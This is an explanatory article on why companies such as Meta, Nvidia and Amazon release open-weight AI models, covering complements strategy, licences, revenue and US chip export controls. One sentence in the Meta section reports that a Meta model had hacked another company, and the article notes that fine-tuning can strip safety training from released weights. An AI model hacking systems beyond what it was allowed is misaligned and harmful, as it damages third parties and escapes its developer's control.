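# Why AI developers release open weights: cheap complements, talent, standards and chip export controls

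## What a developer gives away when it releases model weights

A finished AI model is a very large file of numbers and a much smaller program that computes with them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the file for their best models on their own machines and charge for use. Meta in the United States, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France have published such files for anyone to download. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) put the cost of training a leading open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a survey of possible motives from the Indian think tank Takshashila. Why a company would spend that much and then give the result away is partly a question of business strategy. It has also been a question of foreign policy since October 2022, when the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips.

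A model's weights are the numbers in the file that determine how strongly each part of an input counts towards the output. During training, a program gradually adjusts them using a very large body of text and other data until the model performs well, and after that they stay fixed. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Kotasthane and colleagues, borrowing a distinction from the writer Amit Kumar, call training a stock problem, because a lab can gather a fixed pool of chips and run them for weeks or months. They call inference a flow problem, because the need for chips grows with every user. They estimate that a mass-market AI service needs ten to a hundred times as many chips for inference as for training. Someone who downloads the weights for free therefore gets the product of training but still has to find the hardware for inference.

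The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts models into seven levels of access. At the lowest level, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next level is access only through an app, followed by access through an API, a paid connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's machines. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further on their own data. All of these models are closed, because the developer keeps the weights private. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. At the top two levels, the developer also releases the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

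Companies often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. It also requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama meets neither requirement, because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and releases code only for inference. The difference matters commercially. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without the training code and data, which an open-weight developer keeps.

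### What the developer loses and what it keeps

The most obvious loss is that the developer is no longer the only company that can sell access to the model. Any company with enough hardware can offer it as a service without having to recover the cost of training, so competition pulls the price towards the cost of inference and removes the extra margin that a sole seller could charge. The developer can still earn money from the model, so Kotasthane and colleagues go too far when they write that firms cannot monetise models they let people download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.ai, points out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The framework is concerned with misuse, but an ordinary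 business faces the same hurdle and will often rent the model from another company, which may well be its developer. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists hosting among the ways open-weight companies earn revenue, along with adapting models for particular customers and selling agents that carry out tasks inside a business.

The developer also gives up control over how its model is used. A company that runs its model behind an API can watch for abuse, cut off a customer and fix a fault for everyone at once. Tse and colleagues describe how, after a release, the developer can no longer observe what people do with the model or trace a particular misuse to its source, and users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. A licence can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce such terms, and cite the alleged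 use of Llama for Chinese military purposes. Losing sight of users' requests also hurts the developer commercially, because it learns less about what they want.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back afterwards. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which stops casual downloaders, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it again elsewhere. Corrections reach only the users who choose to install them. This permanence is also part of why a release is valuable to the people who receive it. A business that builds on downloaded weights knows that the file will keep working even if the developer raises its prices, changes its policy or goes out of business.

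That assurance covers only the released model. The developer keeps its data, its staff and what they learned in training, and its name, and it can still hold back the next model. It can also release only part of a model. Kotasthane and colleagues mention that a lab can publish weights without the components that handle images and sound, the software that lets a model use tools, or specialised training recipes. Exclusivity would not have lasted long anyway. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, at under a year; by August Kotasthane and colleagues put it at roughly six months for Chinese developers. A company deciding whether to release is therefore weighing perhaps a few quarters of exclusive sales, with a shrinking lead, against what it hopes to gain.

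### Complements

*Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by Joel Spolsky, a software entrepreneur and former Microsoft product manager, gives the best-known account of what a developer might gain by releasing weights, although it predates the models. Spolsky was explaining why large companies paid programmers to write free software, and he wrote, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." A complement is a product that people usually buy together with another one, as they do petrol and cars, or computers and operating systems. When the price of one falls, demand for the other rises, so a company wants its complements to be as cheap as possible. The lowest price that can last is what Spolsky called the commodity price, which results when many competitors offer indistinguishable goods.

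Suppose buyers will pay 10 for an application together with the model it needs, and running the model costs 1 per buyer. If a single company sells the model and charges 6, the application's seller can keep at most 4. If competition pushes the model's price down to its running cost of 1, the application's seller can keep up to 9, including the 5 that the model's seller used to earn above its costs. Sales may also grow, because a customer who values the pair at only 5 will not buy while the model alone costs 6, but will buy once the model costs 1 and the application costs less than 4.

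The words "at most" and "up to" matter because if several companies sell much the same application, they will compete the 9 away and buyers will keep the gain. *Laws of Tech*, an online essay that extends Spolsky's argument, traces its likely origin to a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian. The essay argues that the total price can be no higher than the value to the buyer, and the price of each part no lower than its running cost. Between those limits, the division depends on who holds the part that nobody else can supply. An extra 5 per sale must also cover training, which would take 40 million sales if the units are dollars and training costs $200 million.

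The example does not by itself explain why a company would release a model. The application's seller could train a model, keep it private and run it for 1, while its competitors went on paying 6. On those numbers, secrecy is the better choice, so the company needs some other reason to publish. It may sell chips or rent out computers, in which case its customers are the ones who need cheap models. It may fear that one supplier of models will become strong enough to charge everyone else high prices, and want a public alternative to hold those prices down. Or it may hope that outsiders will improve the model at their own expense, which is close to what Spolsky thought Netscape wanted when it published the code of its web browser.

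The strategy can also backfire. IBM documented the interfaces of its personal computer so that other firms would make cheap memory cards and disk drives for it. Microsoft, which supplied the operating system, had avoided giving IBM an exclusive licence and sold the same software to every company that copied the machine, so the computer itself became a commodity. Spolsky was harsher about Sun Microsystems, a hardware company that promoted Java, a programming language whose main attraction was that its programs would run on anybody's hardware. He also cautioned that a free product is not necessarily interchangeable with its competitors, which applies to AI models too. Free office software failed to displace Microsoft's because people found it a nuisance to switch.

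### Four reasons to release

One of four reasons commonly given for releasing open weights is that models complement a company's other products. A company that earns its money from advertising, cloud computing or chips gains when models are cheap and plentiful, and can treat the cost of training as an investment in its main business.

Developers also release weights to attract talent. Researchers build their reputations on work that outsiders can read and use, and many dislike secrecy. A lab that publishes can offer them recognition that a closed competitor doesn't, which may matter most when the lab can't match that competitor's pay.

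A developer may also want its model to become the standard that others build on. Each derivative, a model made by modifying the released weights, adds tools and habits that fit one family of models and make it harder to switch to another. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) accordingly treats openness as a relationship between firms, in which the company whose work others build on can keep some influence over them.

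Lastly, a lab may release weights because it has enough chips to train a good model but too few to serve millions of users. Companies with more hardware can then run the model. Kotasthane and colleagues reject the chip shortage as the main explanation for Chinese releases.

They propose a different set of five explanations. Two, low training costs and state-subsidised capital, explain how a Chinese firm can afford to release a model but not why it would. Two more, undercutting American rivals' revenue and selling the infrastructure that models run on, are versions of the complements argument. The fifth, national prestige, overlaps with the talent argument but is a motive for governments as much as for firms.

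### What the chip export controls restrict

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, began to require a licence for selling China any AI chip above certain performance thresholds. BIS was unlikely to grant one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Other rules restrict the tools for making such chips. In November 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes that rule as still fully in force in May 2026. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and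 weaker chips. But in July a senior official told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries, and BIS restricted this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply data centres anywhere that give companies based in China remote use of a significant amount of computing power, and to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the same rule removed a control on model weights themselves, which BIS had written in January 2025 and never enforced.

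### Telling a motive from a justification

Companies tend to explain their releases as a service to science, small businesses or the nation. Spolsky dismissed such explanations as myths and looked for the profit. This is a sensible approach, but it can find a profit motive behind almost any decision. He admitted as much about Netscape, writing that a likelier explanation than strategy was that its managers did not understand the technology and went along with their programmers, whose choice happened to suit the business. Three tests help to separate a company's real motives from the explanations that it or a clever observer offered afterwards.

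One way to explain a release is to ask how the developer makes money. When IBM paid for free software, it was turning into a consulting company, and consultants do well when their clients spend less on software. A firm that sells little besides access to its own models needs a different reason to publish them. Even when a release suits the developer's business, that is only circumstantial evidence of its motive, as Netscape shows.

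Another approach is to look at what the company told investors, staff or regulators. A stock-exchange filing or an internal memo deserves more weight than a launch announcement, because investors can sue over a misleading statement and employees need to know the real plan to carry it out. Submissions to regulators need to be read more carefully, because they are often lobbying. They are most informative when they include something the company would rather not have said.

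The most demanding test of why a developer released its weights is what it did when its circumstances changed, because each of the four reasons should lead to different behaviour. A company that released models to make a complement cheap should lose interest in releasing them once it starts selling models itself. One that released them because it was short of chips should stop once it can get enough. A lab that publishes to attract researchers should continue for as long as those researchers have other offers, and one that wanted to set a standard has reason to tighten its terms once others depend on the standard. Several circumstances usually change at once, so even this test rarely settles a case on its own.

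*Laws of Tech* describes how Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, let anyone use the game's core rules under an open licence in 2000. Ryan Dancey, the executive behind the plan, expected other publishers to adopt the system and sales of the expensive rulebook to rise as a result. Other companies did adopt it, and the game had a major revival in the 2010s. In November 2022, at the height of that revival, Wizards of the Coast tried to introduce a new licence. It backed down only when a coalition of publishers threatened to stop using its material altogether.

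## Meta: free models from a company that sells advertising

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns most of its money from advertising. In an August 2026 article on Meta's AI plans, PPC Land, a trade publication for online marketers, put the company's quarterly advertising revenue at $59.36 billion. Meta released four generations of Llama, its family of open-weight language models, between February 2023 and April 2025. In April 2026 it withheld the weights of its next model, Muse Spark, but that October it published the weights of a later version. Advertising funded all of these models and remained Meta's main source of revenue throughout, so a change in revenue source does not explain either of the 2026 changes in release policy.

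Meta's openness began partly by accident. It offered the first Llama only to researchers who applied for it and agreed not to use it commercially, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights where anyone could download them. Llama 2, released in July 2023, was the first version that businesses could use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, said then that a more open ecosystem would lead to more progress (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*). In its own statement, Meta made the more practical argument that outside developers would find and fix faults quickly and that its teams could learn from how other people used the model.

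### Zuckerberg's business case

Zuckerberg gave a fuller explanation in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 alongside his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Most of the essay is about the benefits to developers and the world, but one part explains why the policy was good for Meta. He began by saying that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing them did not undercut its revenue as it would for a company like OpenAI.

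He then described Meta's fear of depending on another company's platform. Its apps run on other companies' phones, and Apple decides what they may do on an iPhone and takes a cut of some sales. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* (2024) identified this as a main motive. If future products depend on an AI model as today's apps depend on a phone's operating system, the owner of a dominant closed model could impose similar restrictions and fees on Meta.

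Meta could have avoided that by training a good model and keeping it private. Zuckerberg argued that a model supported by only one company would fall behind. He compared closed models with Unix, an operating system that large computer makers once sold in their own closed versions. Linux, a free alternative, overtook those versions because so many people improved it and wrote software for it. Zuckerberg expected AI to "develop in a similar way", as the Columbia Journalism Review noted. Llama would likewise need many outsiders to make tools for it and find cheaper ways to run it. Entrepreneur quoted him as saying that it would also have to stay open "generation after generation" to become the industry standard.

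The last step was about competition. Rival developers were so close together, Zuckerberg argued, that publishing any one model gave away little.

The commonly repeated point about revenue explains why Meta lost little by releasing its models, but not why it would gain from doing so. Meta resembles the application seller in the earlier example, who did better by keeping its model secret. By November 2024, according to Fortune (2024), Llama was behind the assistant in Meta's four main apps, the tools that write text for advertisers, and features of its smart glasses and virtual-reality headset. All of those would have worked just as well with secret weights. The case for publishing therefore rests on Meta's fear of a gatekeeper and on the work it hoped to get from outsiders.

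Releasing Llama openly had another advantage, which Zuckerberg emphasizes less in his essay. Google, Microsoft and Amazon own cloud businesses that can run a model cheaply for customers, and Meta does not. Analysts cited by the Columbia Journalism Review thought this made openness attractive to Meta, because the cloud companies would then host Llama and offer it to customers Meta could not serve.

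### Servers, PyTorch and the expected savings

Meta had given away technology before and believed it had benefited. In 2011 the company, then called Facebook, published the designs of its servers and data centre and founded the Open Compute Project to develop them with other firms. Other large buyers adopted the designs, manufacturers made more of the equipment, and its price fell for everyone, including Facebook. In the 2024 essay, Zuckerberg put the savings at billions of dollars.

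The other precedent is PyTorch, a software library for building and training AI models. Meta's researchers created it, and in 2022 the company handed it to an independent foundation. Much of the field works in PyTorch, so Meta's engineers can often use techniques invented elsewhere immediately, and many new recruits already know it.

On an earnings call in February 2024, Zuckerberg described a policy of sharing general infrastructure, such as Llama and PyTorch, and keeping the products Meta builds with it proprietary, according to The Decoder's *How Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg plans to make money from open-source AI* (2024). He expected outsiders to make the models safer and cheaper to run, and a common standard to make outsiders' inventions easier to adopt. He also said that openness helped with recruiting. On another call that October, he told investors that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD were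 tuning their AI chips to run Llama well, and that Meta benefited along with everyone else.

The savings could be large. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would spend tens of billions of dollars or more on AI over time, so running it 10% more efficiently would save billions. Fortune reported that Meta expected capital spending of up to $40 billion in 2024. A tenth of that is $4 billion, enough to train twenty models at the $200 million that Kotasthane and colleagues estimate for a leading open-weight model in 2026. This comparison overstates the benefit of releasing models, because much of Meta's hardware does other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The 10% was also hypothetical, and Zuckerberg never gave a figure for Llama's actual savings, as he did for Open Compute's.

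Neither precedent fits a language model very well. Meta buys servers, so it gains directly when more factories make them, but it doesn't buy models. Outsiders' improvements to PyTorch go into the code that Meta uses. But when somebody fine-tunes Llama 2 for legal work, that adds nothing to Llama 3, which Meta has to train from scratch, although Meta can borrow the fine-tuning method.

The better parallel is the software people wrote to run Llama. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov began llama.cpp, a free program that let the first Llama run on an ordinary laptop. Meta still benefits from it, and named it among the programs that could run its October 2026 release. But llama.cpp also runs models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and many others. Once those companies were publishing good models, outsiders had reason to keep improving such tools whether or not Meta released anything. Meta could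 then get much of the benefit while keeping its weights private, a weakness in the 2024 argument that Zuckerberg did not discuss.

### The licence and the money from hosts

Meta claimed that it did not sell access to models, but the Llama 2 licence required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Zuckerberg explained the restriction on an earnings call a week after the release. If companies such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google were going to resell Llama, he said, "we should get some portion of the revenue" (quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 2Q'23 Earnings Update*, 2023). According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023), he did not expect much money from this in the near term but hoped that it might amount to something later.

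The licence counted users as of the day Meta released the model, because the rule was aimed at companies that were already very large. A start-up that grew past 700 million users afterwards kept its rights to that version. Another clause prohibited using Llama 2's output to improve competing language models. Llama 3.1's licence allowed this but required the resulting model to have a name beginning with "Llama". The naming requirement suggests that Meta wanted not only cheap models but also public recognition of how much of the industry was building on its work.

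A court filing unredacted in March 2025 showed that Meta took a percentage of the revenue from companies hosting Llama, according to The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* (2025). The filing was part of *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by writers who accused the company of training Llama on pirated books, and it did not identify the hosting companies. The OECD's *Court filing reveals Meta profits from Llama AI amidst copyright lawsuit* (2025) names Amazon's and Google's cloud services and Nvidia. All three were on Meta's public list of hosts, but that does not show that they paid Meta.

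Briefs unsealed the following month contained Meta's internal forecasts. *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright cases, quotes a June 2024 estimate that generative AI would bring in more than $2 billion in 2025. The forecast for the period to 2035 was between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion. The June 2024 estimate came a month before Zuckerberg wrote that selling access was not Meta's business model.

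Meta had tried to keep these figures confidential, which makes them better evidence than a launch announcement. But they come from the briefs of opponents who wanted to show that Meta had profited from the books, and "Gen-AI-driven revenue" could include additional advertising that Meta sold with the help of AI. The sum for 2025 was also small, around 1% of the company's revenue that year. The long-range forecast is harder to reconcile with the idea that Meta regarded its models simply as an expense of the advertising business.

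Meta's capital spending rose to about $72 billion in 2025. In July of that year, its finance chief warned of "similarly significant" growth in 2026, as Fortune (2025) reported, and in January 2026 the company forecast between $115 billion and $135 billion for 2026. Spending on that scale makes any saving from outsiders' work more valuable, and it also gives shareholders a reason to ask what the models themselves will earn.

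### Closing Muse Spark

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed people. Meta had entered a specially tuned version on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and it came second. The version people could download ranked far lower. Meta also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, but then held it back. Also in April, at its first conference for Llama developers, Meta previewed an API for Llama (Huang, 2025, *Meta Plays Catch-Up, But Is It Working?*), an early step towards selling access directly.

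In June Meta paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a letter at the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, which Fortune (2025) noted was a change from the year before. On an earnings call the same day he denied that his thinking had changed much, but said that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run and that he wondered whether releasing those would mainly help competitors (call transcript, Meta, 2025). In October he was still telling investors about "our approach of advancing open source AI" (later transcript, Meta, 2025).

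Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models later. Meta withheld Spark's weights on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026).

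Meta began selling access to Muse Spark in July, according to a New York Times article reprinted as the Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026). On 9 July it renamed its Llama API the Meta Model API and dropped the 700-million-user restriction from the service's terms, a change logged in ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026). The change did not affect the licences for Llama's weights, which required the largest platforms to ask Meta's permission. But once Meta was selling access, it had reason to admit those platforms as paying customers.

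In August Meta launched Muse Code, a programming assistant that runs on the newer Muse Spark 1.2. Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) listed a standard rate of $1.25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $4.25 per million of output, and a "contributor" rate of $0.10 and $0.20. If contributors get the discount in exchange for letting Meta learn from their work, as the name suggests, its size gives some idea of how much the usage data is worth that a developer can't collect when others run its published weights.

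### The promise of August 2026

On 10 August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026). Press accounts disagreed about the larger model, Muse Spark. The Oman Observer said it would remain closed, while Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) and Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported a promise to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

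Meta did publish the weights, on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's new name, Muse Spark Open, and *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta's PyTorch team, confirms that it is Muse Spark 1.2. The disagreement probably arose because the New York Times treated Glimmer as the open version of Spark, calling the two nearly identical. Glimmer is actually a family of smaller models that Meta distilled from Spark, as Nolan (2026) explained in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*.

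Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, and uses 42 billion of them at a time. It differs from the version that Meta sells only in its extra safety training, which Meta added because people would run the model without the filters and monitoring of an online service. Meta promoted it as a model that people could run at home on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers.

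The licences also differ. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) called Glimmer's licence "permissive". Spark Open has "limited commercial terms". Meta says these let many developers use it for free, which suggests that it kept the right to charge others, as it did with Llama.

Zuckerberg's argument had changed since 2024. He now wrote mostly about the balance of power, saying that if a few companies or governments control the most capable AI, everybody else will be worse off, so the safest course is to spread it widely. He said much less about what openness would do for Meta and, as PPC Land pointed out, did not mention advertising, Facebook or Instagram. He did write that people who wanted more computing power for their AI would be able to pay for it through an auction. He also said that Meta would resume releasing "some" open models.

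In 2024 he argued that publishing a model gave away little because competitors were so close. In 2026 he described the same close competition but concluded that even a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument. Meta launched Muse Code with Spark 1.2 on 5 August and kept the model's weights private for about ten weeks before publishing them.

Zuckerberg also used the essay to lobby Washington. He supported American controls on chip exports, which he credited with slowing foreign labs, but opposed restrictions on foreign open models. He asked the government to reconsider its rules on training data and distillation so that American open models could compete, and defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Three years earlier, Meta's licence for Llama 2 had forbidden developers to learn from the model in this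 way. Looser rules on training data would also help Meta, which authors had sued over pirated books. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future supported open-source AI but told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems (*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026).

### Why the policy changed

Meta could afford to give Llama away because it makes its money from advertising. Giving it away may also have helped that business, since cheap AI helps small businesses make advertisements. But Meta relied on advertising just as much when it kept Muse Spark's weights closed, so something else must have changed.

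Llama 4's failure is the most popular explanation for Meta's turn to a closed model. Griffin and Wagner (2026) write in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that Llama "underwhelmed Silicon Valley" and that Meta hired a new team and changed direction. The New York Times also reports that Meta turned to a closed model after falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The timing fits, but a company whose model is behind its rivals' has less to lose by publishing it, and Muse Spark was itself behind when Meta kept it closed. Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open weights in August partly to regain momentum after its models had fallen short. Being behind doesn't explain much if it led Meta both to close its models and to reopen them. Llama 4 probably mattered more because the people responsible for the old policy lost their influence after it failed. Many of the original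 Llama researchers had already left.

The recruiting argument weakened at about the same time. In early 2024 Zuckerberg told investors that researchers liked working on open systems. In July 2025, when Meta was hiring aggressively, he told them, according to Meta, that people were joining because it could build leading models, reach billions of users and offer "unparalleled compute", without mentioning openness. A company that can offer researchers huge salaries and more chips than almost any other company has less need to attract them by letting them publish.

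Meta said it withheld Spark for safety reasons, and that explanation deserves some credence. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, and the additional training in Spark Open suggests that Meta did take that risk seriously. Yet in August, days after one of its models had hacked another company, an incident that Chan and Ortutay mention, Meta promised to release a newer version of the same model. In the essay, Zuckerberg called it the "most dangerous scenario" for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Extra training and a new release process, in which Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria, could explain the change of mind. But users can remove such training by fine-tuning, so it is a weak reason to change course on a release that can't be undone. Safety may well have delayed the release without being the main reason Meta originally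 withheld the model.

Meta also had reason to worry about helping rivals. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it included smaller models made by training Llama on R1's output. Chinese military researchers had also used Llama. Zuckerberg's remark about competitors that July shows that the problem was on his mind, but he made it in passing and was talking about very large models. Meta has not given this as its reason for closing Spark, and by October 2026 it was offering an 816-billion-parameter model to everyone, including rivals.

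Meta's wish to sell access fits the sequence of events best. The company previewed an API for Llama in April 2025, kept its next major model closed, and started charging for access to that model in July 2026. It kept the weights of Spark 1.2 to itself for ten weeks before releasing them with limits on commercial use. On 12 October, three days before that release, it introduced Muse Wonder, its most advanced model so far, as part of a drive for subscription income (Faridi, 2026, *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks*). The model powers the Muse app, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user. Zuckerberg expects the agent to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026).

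This is roughly what one would expect from a company that used to want cheap models and now wants to sell them. But Meta resumed the releases a month after it began charging, which it would not have done if its motive had changed completely. Part of the old reasoning may survive in a different form. If Meta's main AI product is going to be an agent that knows its user's friends, habits and messages, then an older model is only one part of the product, and Meta loses little by letting others have it. Free weights also help Meta argue in Washington for looser rules on training data and present itself as the American rival to DeepSeek and Alibaba.

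Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on the day it announced them, when each was its best model. It has not promised to do the same with Muse Wonder. If it releases those weights once a successor is on sale, it will have settled into selling its newest model and giving away the previous one. Otherwise, Spark Open will look more like a release timed for political benefit.

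## Nvidia and Amazon: free models from companies that sell computing power

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI runs on, and Amazon rents out computers through its cloud business, AWS. Both benefit from free models more directly than Meta, which had to hope that outsiders' work on Llama would eventually lower its own costs. Anyone who downloads a model needs hardware to run it, and the company that sells or rents out that hardware earns money whether the model came from Nvidia, Mistral or Alibaba.

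Closed models need hardware too, so a free model helps a hardware seller only if it increases the total amount of computing or moves work onto that seller's machines. Without the developer's margin, each request costs the customer less but takes just as much computing, so if customers then make more requests, they need more chips. McGraw Hill's *Why AI's Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI*, an article for business students, makes roughly this argument about Nvidia. The argument is weaker when the free model is much smaller than the one it replaces, because usage then has to grow just to keep chip sales level.

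Hardware sellers also do better with many customers than with a few very large ones. The largest buyers can negotiate hard, and some design their own chips, as Google does with Broadcom and Amazon does with its Trainium line, whereas a hospital running a free model can do neither. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a regulatory filing, splits Nvidia's data-centre sales for the quarter to 25 October 2026 into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud and internet companies and $47.5 billion from smaller clouds, industry and other businesses. Sales to the smaller buyers grew 195% in a year, which implies growth of about 70% for the largest ones. Open models may have contributed, but smaller clouds such as CoreWeave also rent chips to closed developers, so the figures can't show how much.

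Amazon's advantage is simpler. AWS has to share revenue with Anthropic when it sells access to Claude, but it doesn't have to pay the developer of a free model. Alibaba also has a cloud business and is in a similar position.

Neither company wants free models to ruin the closed developers, though, because Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. Both stand to gain from free models, which add to demand for computing power and help guard against any one lab becoming too powerful a customer or supplier.

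### Nemotron and what it has to earn

Nemotron is Nvidia's family of open-weight models. The largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion parameters and is meant to direct agents through long tasks. AWS offered it from the day of its release, according to HKU SPACE's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*, which reproduces the announcement.

Nvidia publishes more than most open-weight developers. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), Nvidia's founder and then its chief executive, counted more than 500 models and 250 datasets that the company had put on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The datasets include much of the text that Nvidia used to train earlier Nemotron models, so outsiders can come closer to rebuilding those models than to rebuilding Llama. Nvidia's licence for the earlier models also allowed commercial use and modification.

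Huang's stated reason was that open models let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training it from scratch, and so bring it to factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. All of these users would also need chips, which Nvidia sells, but he did not mention this.

Chip sales could easily pay for such a model. Suppose it costs $100 million. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the October quarter, so each extra dollar of sales leaves about 75 cents after the cost of making the chips, and about $134 million of extra sales would repay the model. The company's sales in the first three quarters of its financial year were $81.6 billion, $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives Nvidia's forecast for the fourth as about $130 billion. That makes roughly $424 billion for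 the year. The model would have to increase sales by 0.03%, or about three hours' worth.

Even a more expensive model would pay for itself with a small increase in Nvidia's sales. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that a leading open-weight model costs $200 million, which Nvidia would recover with $267 million of extra sales. To recover the cost of a $1 billion-a-year programme, it would need $1.3 billion, or 0.3% of its annual sales. For comparison, Nvidia's operating expenses, which cover research on all its products as well as marketing and administration, were $9.2 billion in the October quarter.

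The calculation's weak point is its assumption that a free model leads to extra chip sales. If Nvidia is already selling every chip it can get made, another good model makes the queue longer or the price higher, but Nvidia doesn't sell more chips until production catches up. Nobody could check the effect in the accounts either, because Nvidia gave its fourth-quarter forecast a range of 3% either way, or $3.9 billion, which is 29 times the extra sales in question. The calculation therefore shows that Nvidia can afford to give models away on a very slight expectation of benefit, but not that it has benefited.

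They also don't explain why Nvidia trains its own models when it profits from everyone else's. Nemotron is not especially good. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 3.0 on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office tasks carried out by agents, in a comparison that Amazon (2026) published with its new model. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 49.7 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 73.3. Amazon was promoting a competing model, but it took those scores from an independent leaderboard. A business choosing a free model for agents in December 2026 would probably have picked one of the others, and quite possibly would have run it on Nvidia's chips.

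One plausible reason is technical. Nvidia optimised Nemotron 3 Ultra for NVFP4, a compact number format it designed for its recent chips, and other developers can learn how to use the format from a published model. Nvidia also learns what future chips will need by training models on current ones. Another plausible reason is that Nvidia may not always be able to rely on other companies' open models. Meta closed its best model for six months in 2026, and some Chinese developers have been adapting theirs to Huawei's chips. Nvidia could learn the technical lessons from a private model, but others can use its model as an alternative only if it is public.

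### Ergo

Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026 at its annual AWS conference. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion at a time, and Amazon designed it for programming and other long tasks that an agent carries out alone. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens to run it on AWS.

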